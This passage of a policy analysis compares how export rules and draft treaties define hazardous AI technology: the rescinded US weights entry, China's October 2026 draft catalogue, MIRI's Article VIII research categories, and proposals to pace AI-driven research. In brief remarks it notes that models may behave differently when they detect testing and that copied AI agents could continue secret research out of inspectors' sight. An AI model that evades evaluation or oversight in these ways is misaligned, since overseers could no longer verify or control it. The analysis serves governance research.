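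### The end of the entry

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two or three days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The text stayed in the federal regulations for another 18 months. In February 2026 the White House budget office received a replacement rule for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, confirmed that the old rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also found that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. During this period 4E091 was an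 extreme example of a listing that covered a technology but still allowed it, since the department had promised in advance not to act on any violation.

The department formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed entry 4E091. The department had never enforced the rule, so the definition cannot be judged by licensing decisions. The rule's withdrawal is also weak evidence against the definition, because industry and allied governments had protested the effects of the whole rule, most of which concerned chips.

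The new rule has no entry for weights and is aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals 2,500 chips at 4,800 units each, the American threshold for the most tightly controlled chips. The bureau wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, so the rule covers some of the computation that 4E091 did not. It still needed an exception based on purpose, for the "commercial recommender systems" that online shops and social media companies use.

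The department has also restricted models by name. On 12 June 2026 it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Newer versions of Fable have since been released to the public. The directive clearly identified the models it covered, but it treated using a model over the internet as an export, whereas the 2025 rule had deliberately left such use unrestricted.

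## China's 2026 draft list of AI technologies

China restricts the export of knowledge through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies cannot export anything in the prohibited part and need a licence to export anything in the restricted part. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology write the catalogue together. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, counts the July 2025 revision as the fourth.

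An earlier revision came during the dispute over TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. Two weeks later the ministries added "personalised information push services" based on data analysis to the restricted part of the list. This describes the software that chooses which videos a TikTok user sees next, so ByteDance would have needed a licence to sell that software with the app, which gave the Chinese government a say in the sale. The entry had no threshold, so it also covered the software an online shop uses to recommend shoes.

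### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed a much larger addition of 40 technologies in Announcement No. 48. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Across the three fields, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

The AI entries do not all use the same test. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, covers many of them, and they fall into four groups. Several concern agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

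| What defines the entry | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Large models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited |
| Training data | Large models trained on "important data" | Restricted |
| Customer | High-performance agents mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Prohibited |
| Size or capability | Large models that pass any of three thresholds | Restricted |
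| Size or capability | Agents that reach certain performance figures | Restricted |
| Engineering method | Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code | Prohibited |
| Engineering method | Using AI to find software flaws, designing AI chips, linking 10,000 or more chips | Restricted |

The data entries are probably the easiest to apply, because a developer can find out what data a model was trained on without predicting what the model will do. Chinese law reserves "core data" for information that bears most directly on national security and the economy, and "important data" is the next level down. These entries would cover even a small, weak model if it had been trained on such data, which makes sense if officials are worried that a foreign buyer could extract state secrets from it.

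The method entries come closest to naming a hazard. Malicious code that rewrites itself is harder for antivirus programs to recognise, and few buyers have a legitimate use for it. But defenders look for software flaws to repair them, which may be why the ministries proposed to restrict that technology rather than prohibit it. The two technologies are hard to separate in a general-purpose model that has both capabilities.

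The entry for agents covers planning software that can break a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps, systems that run at least 60 agents at once, and software that can choose among 200 or more outside tools with 90% accuracy. These figures are less precise than they look, because an agent's accuracy depends on the jobs it is given. A company that wanted to stay below 80% could test its agent on harder jobs. The entry would need a standard set of tasks, and 荣 mentions none.

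These figures could also cover a lot of office software. According to 荣, Tencent, Alibaba and two other Chinese companies might need licences to transfer their productivity agents abroad. Another entry, aimed at military uses, covers software that makes decisions within 200 milliseconds, controls at least ten units and beats 90% of people at a standard game. Chinese companies have already built programs that do this in the video game *StarCraft II*. They could still sell games abroad, but might need a licence to transfer the decision-making software behind them.

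### The threshold of two trillion parameters

The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in the American entry for model weights.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

荣 names three models above the parameter threshold: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Chan (2026) points out in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the announcement names none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and so falls below the threshold, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten.

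Parameter count is a weak guide to capability because it leaves out how much training the parameters received. A file of 2 trillion random numbers would meet the threshold and produce gibberish. The count also ignores how many of its parameters a model uses for each token. The 6 × *N* × *D* rule of thumb for training operations, applied to two invented models, shows how much this matters:

| Model | Total parameters | In use per token | Tokens | Training operations |
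|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| B | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 20 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |

Developers use about 38 times as much computation on model B, which would probably make it much more capable, but only model A passes the parameter threshold.

Model B would still need a licence, because it passes the threshold for operations. So the parameter test matters only for big models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and do not rank in the top ten for ability. The test still has two practical advantages. A developer knows the parameter count before training starts, whereas nobody knows a model's rank until it is finished. An inspector with a copy of the model can also count its parameters, but would have to rely on the developer's records to learn how many operations were used to train it.

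Unlike every fixed number in the record so far, the top-ten test never needs to be updated. But a company can't be sure from one month to the next whether its model is covered. If a competitor releases something better, a model in tenth place drops to eleventh and may no longer need a licence, even though it has not changed. The many rankings of AI models also disagree, and 荣 does not say which one officials would use.

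### What the draft leaves out

The Commerce Ministry says the vast majority of AI technologies would remain freely exportable. For the rest, a spokesperson quoted by Xinhua, China's state news agency, said the main question was whether restricted technology leaves China. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces (APIs), because the model stays with its owner. Small versions that run on a customer's own device would also be exempt. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would need a licence.

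The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Developers could get an automatic licence to open-source models they have not yet released, according to 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The ministry says automatic licensing lets exporters proceed more or less as soon as they report. Automatic licensing would also apply to joint research abroad and to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

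Suppose Moonshot trains a successor to Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters and plans to publish its weights. A bank in Singapore wants to use the model. If the draft became law as written, the rules would work roughly like this:

| What Moonshot does | Before publishing the weights | After publishing them |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the bank use the model through an API | No licence | No licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers in Singapore | Automatic licence | No licence |
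| Gives the bank a copy for its own servers | Ordinary licence | No licence, since the bank can download it |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence | Already done |
| Sells the bank an unpublished training method on the list | Ordinary licence | Ordinary licence |

If officials refused to let Moonshot give the bank a copy, Moonshot could apparently get round the refusal by publishing the model. The American entry for model weights had the same gap. Unlike the American entry, the Chinese draft would require a licence to publish a restricted model, even if the licence is automatic. Officials would learn about the release beforehand and could in principle make the procedure stricter for a model that alarmed them. But granting the licence as soon as a company reports the release would leave no time to test whether the model is dangerous.

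The exclusion for public technology also makes the prohibited entries circular. A Chinese company presumably could not get a licence to publish a tool for mutating malicious code, but once anyone had published the same technique, in China or elsewhere, the catalogue would no longer cover it. Bernstein had made the same complaint about the Munitions List.

### Registration before the list is final

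The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November 2026, and it appears to have still been a draft in early December. But one part took effect immediately, on 16 October. It requires companies to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, until the revised catalogue comes into force. This includes exports that were already under way.

Under Announcement No. 48, a company has to register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there, when a foreign party takes over the owner of the technology, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It must state on the form who the recipient is, what the technology is for and how much the deal is worth. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), said the rules could affect investments and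 company sales as well as ordinary technology deals.

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Both are prominent companies that the government wants to succeed abroad, so they are not a good sample, and a small company might wait longer.

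### National advantage and preventing harm

The Commerce Ministry gives safety as a main reason for the AI entries. It warns that terrorists or other non-state groups could attack critical infrastructure with tools that generate malicious code, and it wants to keep AI under human control. It also says that it wants to encourage open-source work and that the revision is routine and does not target any country.

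Chinese experts quoted in state media are more concerned with keeping valuable technology in China. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, told the Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026) that regular revisions help stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December for at least $2 billion, and the Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. Under the draft, a similar takeover could need a licence if the company's agent met the performance figures.

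Foreign analysts mostly discuss the draft as a move in a trade conflict. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Chan it could be a response to Western rules on whose technology may be used in AI and telecommunications. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said the draft showed how fragile the trade truce with the United States was and warned of American retaliation, according to China Money Network. In the same report, Leonhard Xu, a consultant in Berlin, cautioned that an export control is usually not a ban.

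The draft supports both readings, but most of it fits national advantage better. It would prohibit companies from exporting methods for making some of the newest efficient solar cells, which aren't dangerous. The top-ten test measures whether a model is ahead of its competitors. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). When the ministries revised the catalogue in 2025, their notice left technologies with both civilian and military uses to a separate system of export controls.

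Leaving API access open fits either aim. It lets Chinese companies earn money abroad without giving away their models, and it lets them watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which they cannot do once the customer has the weights. The lenient treatment of open-source releases fits neither aim well, because publication gives the technology to both rivals and criminals. The most likely explanation is that China wants developers around the world to build on Chinese models. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, reports that officials had discussed a stricter policy in July, which would have restricted foreign access to the best Chinese models.

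The difference between the two aims matters most when a technology gets old. A country loses little by sharing a method its competitors have already matched, so it makes sense to take that method off a list meant to preserve a lead. But a dangerous method can become more dangerous as it gets cheaper and more people can use it. If AI that writes malicious code became ordinary, the ministry, going by its promise, would probably remove it from the catalogue just when many more criminals could afford it. Someone drafting a list of hazards could borrow the entry on malicious code, but not the ranking or the rule for removing old technology.

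The catalogue also controls only what leaves China. One new biomedical entry would prohibit companies from exporting techniques for genetically modifying disease-causing microbes and for enhancing them by growing them through many generations, according to Yicai Global. The American policy of July 2026 instead stops federal money from paying for some of the same experiments. The Chinese entry would not stop a laboratory in China from making a more dangerous virus, which could leak and spread abroad.

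## A draft treaty's categories of restricted AI research

Every list so far controls either the transfer of a technology or the spending of public money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would make some AI research itself illegal, even if the researchers pay for it themselves and never show anyone the results. Article VIII sets out the categories and is probably the fullest attempt yet to list hazardous AI research.

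The draft exists in two versions. The first, *Article VIII*, appeared online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Four MIRI researchers published a narrower version that November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Both are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. The drafters think that could take decades. They want the United States and China to lead the agreement, but they acknowledge that neither government is ready to.

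### Why the treaty restricts research as well as chips

The treaty's main limit is on computing power. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American entry for model weights, and requires approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Owners of more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

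Better training methods would gradually defeat these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take a hundredth as many in *n* years:

3ⁿ = 100, so n ≈ 4.2

After a little over four years, a developer could therefore reach that ability in a training run too small to need permission. Progress can also come in jumps. By one cited estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. An approach other than machine learning might need far less computing power from the start.

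Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the limits on computing power from failing. Their treaty also doesn't exempt published research. Countries would have to stop people from publishing, teaching, funding or hosting prohibited research, so a developer could not escape the rule by posting a method online, as the American and Chinese rules for model weights would have allowed.

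### Monitored and prohibited research

A new international body, the Research Controls division, would divide restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and report it to the division, and nobody could carry out "prohibited" research (the book version calls it "banned"). The division would include a representative from each member country. It would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could change the categories under a procedure set out elsewhere in the treaty.

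This split makes over-inclusion less serious, since a harmless project might only have to accept monitoring. But neither version specifies which categories belong to which class. A researcher could learn from the treaty that a project was restricted, but not whether it had to be reported or was a crime. The division would have to settle that later, and the text sets no deadline, so the researcher could wait as long as Bernstein, who waited three years for a ruling on his mathematics paper.

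The power to redraw the categories is useful because the field changes quickly, but it also makes the treaty's effect depend heavily on who serves in the division. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has written about how governments might ban research into human-level AI, warned in an online discussion of the draft that such a committee would face strong pressure to loosen the rules and could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it had not.

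National agencies would enforce the restrictions. They would set penalties, keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, and run a secure system for reporting prohibited discoveries made by accident. Under the book's Article IX, inspectors could monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to do restricted research, but the November version drops "whereabouts".

### Two versions of the categories

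| Subject | Version published with the book | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for the most advanced models | Any improvement in capability, or in the efficiency of "development, deployment, or use" | Training methods that would "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence, or "dramatically" cut the computing power needed for development |
| Training spread over many sites | All such methods, and any designed for widely available hardware | Methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that are designed to evade the computing limits |
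| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| AI chips | Advances in manufacturing, and faster or more efficient designs | The same |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt if the work does not advance "general cognitive capabilities" |

The book version would restrict a lot of harmless work. It would cover an engineer who found a way to run a leading chatbot on less electricity, because that improves the efficiency of its use. It might also cover a mathematician who wrote a better rule-based program for scheduling trains, because the category of research into AI "beyond machine learning" has no exception for weak or specialised systems.

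The November version no longer restricts either. Scher and colleagues say they want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, so that people can keep developing things like self-driving cars and medical software. But they narrowed the categories with adverbs instead of thresholds, and do not say how large an improvement must be to count as significant or dramatic.

The narrower wording also leaves out work that the drafters say they need to stop. In their notes on the article, they write that the prohibition would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", and they give the steady accumulation of such improvements as a reason for restricting research. A clause limited to dramatic savings exempts most of that accumulation. The notes also include methods for running a finished model among the advances to be stopped, while the clause mentions only training.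 On both points, the notes fit the book version better than the text they accompany.

The November version of the draft treaty begins by restricting "only" research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification, but then lists more efficient AI chips without any qualifier. This makes it unclear whether a company would be allowed to design a phone chip that runs a voice assistant on less power.

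The book version is easier to defend if the drafters are right about the stakes, because missing a dangerous paper would then do far more harm than restricting a harmless one. The best argument for the November version is that governments are more likely to sign a treaty that leaves most of their AI industry alone, and a broad list has no effect if nobody adopts it.

### Five projects under the November text

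The following projects are invented, though people are working on similar things.

| Project | Book version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train general-purpose models | Restricted | Restricted if the saving is "dramatic" |
| A study of a model's inner workings that also cuts its running costs | Restricted | Probably not restricted |
| A protein model whose design also works for language | Restricted once it improves the methods behind advanced models | Exempt at first, perhaps restricted later |
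| Training a model across hospitals without sharing patient records | Restricted | Unclear |
| An AI agent that runs safety experiments unattended | Restricted only if it improves the methods behind advanced models | Probably not restricted |

Suppose the cheaper training method saves 20% of the operations. Few people would call that dramatic, so the team could probably publish it. But if nine teams each found a separate saving of 20%, together they would cut the number of operations by a factor of about 7.5 (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13), slightly more than the estimate for the transformer, and no single team would have broken the rule. The Research Controls division could count related papers together, but then the ninth team's work would be illegal because of what the other eight had done. A team also doesn't know how much a method will save until it has run the experiment, and running it may itself be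 the offence.

Researchers studying a model's inner workings to detect deception find that a third of the network does nothing when the model answers most questions, so a company can skip that part and run the model more cheaply. The November text restricts training methods and reductions in the resources needed to develop a model. The finding directly lowers only the cost of running a model, but a strict official could still restrict it. Companies now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems many times and rewarding good answers, so a model that is cheaper to run is also cheaper to train this way.

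The protein model is exempt at first because the draft treaty gives drug discovery as an example of a permitted application. Two months after publication, another group discovers that language models built on the same network design cost a fifth as much to train. The first group has now published something that would dramatically reduce the cost of general-purpose AI, although it had no reason to expect this. Similarly, the Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 built it for machine translation. The horsepox synthesis raised the same difficulty in biology.

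Hospitals already use the fourth project's approach, which is often called federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends only the changes to the model to a central computer, which combines them. If the researchers find a way to do this over slow connections with little communication, someone could use the same method to train a much larger model on small groups of chips hidden in different places. The article restricts training methods that make this possible. But it also exempts medical work that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", and spreading training across sites does not make a model more capable, so the article would both restrict and exempt the project.

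The agent in the last project designs experiments on how to detect deception in AI models, writes the code, runs it overnight and plans the next experiment in the morning. Article VIII has no category for using AI to do research, and this agent's purpose is safety. But it could probably also look for better training methods if someone changed its instructions. The drafters wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do research that would much advance the development of superintelligence. That assessment quickly became outdated. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had about the same amount of time.

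### Safety research and capability research

The treaty is meant to let safety research continue during the halt, so it must distinguish research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable. The two kinds of research often overlap. For example, safety researchers helped develop a method of training models on human ratings so that the models would do what people wanted, and companies used this method to turn language models into popular chatbots.

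In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues measured one form of the overlap. They combined models' results on ordinary tests of ability into a single "capabilities score", then checked how closely results on safety tests correlated with it. About half of the safety tests correlated closely, including many tests of alignment, truthfulness and resistance to fixed sets of misleading inputs. Tests of bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had relatively little correlation with the score. Measures of sycophancy and of the risk that a model could help with weapons were negatively correlated with it.

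The study is old for this field. Because it compared test scores, not research projects, it does not show that half of safety research makes models more capable. It does show that a company could make a model more capable and present the higher score as progress on safety. If a treaty exempted any work that raised scores on a safety test, many ordinary improvements in capability would qualify.

Newer work mostly tries to draw the line rather than measure the overlap. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) seek a definition for rules that would limit how much computing power companies use to improve AI. They set three conditions: restricting the listed activities should substantially slow AI progress, companies should not be able to escape the limits by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree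 on how to classify an activity.

Westover and Sheffield point out that a simple definition covering everything an AI company does would meet all three. They propose something narrower so that companies can spend the rest of their computing power on safety and on giving outsiders access to their models. But they think the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety research and narrow product development if officials found the definition too hard to apply. The November treaty text instead added an exemption for specific applications.

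The overlap also affects what a slowdown would achieve. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the basic model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. The more useful result is that a company loses little by committing to a fixed share for safety before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also makes AI more capable.

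A halt would not stop all safety research, since researchers could keep studying existing models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, but that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. If he is right, a treaty could permit much safety work without judging its effects on future models. It would still have to judge safety work that involves new training methods.

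### Precursors, outcomes and intentions

Hernández (2025), a lawyer, objects in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* to proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. Hernández argues that a rule defined by a catastrophe cannot take effect until the catastrophe has happened, when nobody may be left to enforce it, and that the law should instead prohibit specific precursors. Nuclear agreements do this with thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile's capacity to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

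Vague wording would be especially dangerous if the only penalty were a fine. Hernández expects company lawyers to treat an AGI ban like tax law, where large firms stay just inside the rules and still do most of what the law was meant to prevent. The MIRI treaty is less vulnerable to this because its penalties must be large enough to deter violations and could include prison.

By this standard, the November text is in some ways worse than the earlier book version. The book version mostly lists precursors, such as any method for spreading training over many sites. In the November text, whether such a method is restricted depends on predicting an outcome, namely whether it would lead towards superintelligence.

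Hernández's examples of precursors are an AI system's abilities to copy itself without help, gather resources on a large scale and deceive people systematically. Hernández offers these only as illustrations, and they describe finished systems, so they would not tell a researcher whether a new training method was legal. They are also much harder to measure than plutonium, which an inspector can weigh, because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

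Benson-Tilsen is less worried about vague definitions, since courts already apply them. To convict someone of murder, for example, a court has to decide what the killer intended. Benson-Tilsen has suggested several tests for separating research into general AI from work on a particular problem, though he described the tests as bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. The tests give different results for the protein model.

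| Suggested test | Result for the protein model |
|---|---|
| Researchers must declare a specific task | Allowed |
| The reasons for finding the work promising must be specific to the field | Allowed, if the team was thinking only about proteins |
| The system must stop working without specialist knowledge of the field | Possibly prohibited, if the design is general |
| Nobody may be able to copy the system into another field and have it work well | Prohibited, once someone has tried it on language |

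The tests based on what researchers say or intend can be applied before the work begins, but a dishonest team can pass them by describing its project carefully. Cheating is much harder on a test of whether the system works in another field. But that test requires building the system and trying it there, so the dangerous experiment has in effect been carried out before anyone knows whether it was legal.

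Benson-Tilsen also argues that a ban would slow research even if people could evade it, because most researchers want to publish and want others to think well of their work. The student Wilcox, for example, was afraid to send his exploits abroad, although the drafters of the intrusion software entry said that it did not cover exploits. A vague rule with severe penalties is likely to deter careful people from harmless as well as hazardous work, and it may have less effect on someone determined to build superintelligence.

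In the same online discussion, Aaron Scher, a lead author of the November draft, conceded that the drafters did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII. He said he would probably work on the question next.

### Experiments on a few chips

Scher's next paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), describes 28 possible methods for governments to check that other countries are obeying a ban, but leaves open which research the ban would cover. The methods include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, auditors inside companies and software that inspects researchers' code.

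The paper reports a finding by Peter Barnett, another of the treaty's authors, that makes the definition more important. Barnett estimated how much computing power it took to develop each of the new methods behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half had needed fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent, or around 10²¹ operations in total.

The treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring and requires no approval for training runs below 10²² operations. Researchers could therefore have developed about half of these methods while staying well below both limits. Under the drafters' assumptions about chip utilization, eight H100s would perform 10²¹ operations in about a day and a half. The chips would cost roughly $250,000, which is too much for most hobbyists but not for a small company. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

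The finding covers only two models, and new methods also have to be tested at a larger scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important methods help much more at a large scale. A secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas were worth using, and inspectors would be more likely to notice a larger set of chips. Inspectors could also check the code for large training runs and refuse any run that used an unfamiliar method. Someone could still invent the method, but these checks could keep them from using it on monitored chips.

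For small experiments, governments would have to rely on people to obey the law or report those who did not. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. There are also fairly few people to watch, perhaps tens of thousands. But whistleblowers need to know what to report, and software that inspects code needs criteria for what to flag. Researchers could register their plans for officials to check, but Scher acknowledges that it is "inherently difficult" to predict what research will lead to.

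Some definitions would be much easier to check. If a treaty prohibited all new training, inspectors would only have to tell whether chips were training a model or running one. But such a ban would also end most of the medical and scientific work that the November text protects. Scher thinks most realistic definitions will be harder to enforce.

Neither version of Article VIII mentions training data, although better data can make a model more capable without any change in method. Scher accepts that a treaty might need to restrict improvements in data and that these would be hard to define. A treaty could limit how much of a model's training data other AI systems generate.

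AI research agents could weaken enforcement further. A person who helps with a secret project can leave, talk to a journalist or refuse the work. Agents are software, so they are easy to copy and much harder to find than people, and they can continue the research wherever someone has enough chips to run them.

### Proposals to slow automated AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" AI research done by AI systems, or control how fast it advances. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work.

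Most of the proposals restrict a resource or a tool instead of a kind of idea. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a waiting period, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei describes AI's role in building AI as a spectrum, from models writing code for filtering data, as they have for years, to a model building its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He wants a "principled way to draw a line" between them, and a waiting period removes the need to sort the research by method.

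Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). The commitment applies to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. The word "aimed" is also a weakness, because it makes the rule depend on purpose. Anthropic could use a new model from the first day for a safety project that also produced a cheaper training method. A company could prevent this by barring the new model from all research during the waiting period, but its safety researchers would then have to work with an older model.

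Lifland (2026) estimates the effect of these delays in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement in a company's models would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

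Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research and have independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19% and uses the rest to serve more customers and do more safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of progress by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates caps as roughly equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and a combination of the two as ideal.

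Westover and Sheffield defined capability research because a cap needs such a definition. They treat work that uses little computing power as negligible. That is reasonable for a rule about how companies divide up their chips, but Barnett's finding suggests that some important ideas would barely count toward the cap. The cap would still slow the large experiments that show which ideas are worth using.

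An earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests temporarily pausing improvements to the most advanced models. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models. Officials would not have to separate safety research from capability research, because the pause would prevent both from training new models.

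An agreement between the United States and China would also have to address what each side gives up. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* considers a deal that would limit the use of AI to improve AI methods. China has fewer advanced chips, so better methods are its main hope of catching up. It would have little reason to accept such a limit while the United States kept restricting its supply of chips. LawAI therefore proposes giving China equal access to chips in return. The same objection applies to Article VIII, which restricts research on both better training methods and better chips.

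IFP wants the government to prepare to slow automated research, but not to slow it yet. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that evaluates AI models, specify in advance which automated research activities pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power into safety research or useful products. IFP warns that without preparation, a frightening incident could push governments into badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also prevent people from using AI for other purposes.

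## Rules that supplement or replace a list

Lawmakers can cover hazards they haven't named in advance by banning a harmful purpose, making exporters act on what they know about a customer, declaring a whole subject secret from the start, or testing a finished product. Governments have tried all of these, usually alongside a list.

### Chemical weapons and the general-purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and is run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit the purpose. Diplomats call this test the general-purpose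 criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

Chlorine is therefore a chemical weapon when an army puts it into shells, but not when a water company keeps it to disinfect a reservoir. The condition about quantities gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory that says it is studying antidotes but holds a tonne of nerve agent fails this condition, whatever its director intends.

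The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly determine what countries must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 covers the most toxic chemicals known to have been used as weapons. A chemical left off the schedules is monitored less, but using it to poison someone is still illegal.

The schedules stayed the same for more than twenty years, despite published reports that Soviet scientists had studied a more toxic group of nerve agents, the novichoks. In March 2018 someone used a novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The same chemical killed someone that summer. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

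Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two broad families of Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) estimates that these families contain about 300 billion possible molecules, even on a restricted count. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven molecules. Critics said the broad version would include some substances of relatively low toxicity and might still miss other new agents.

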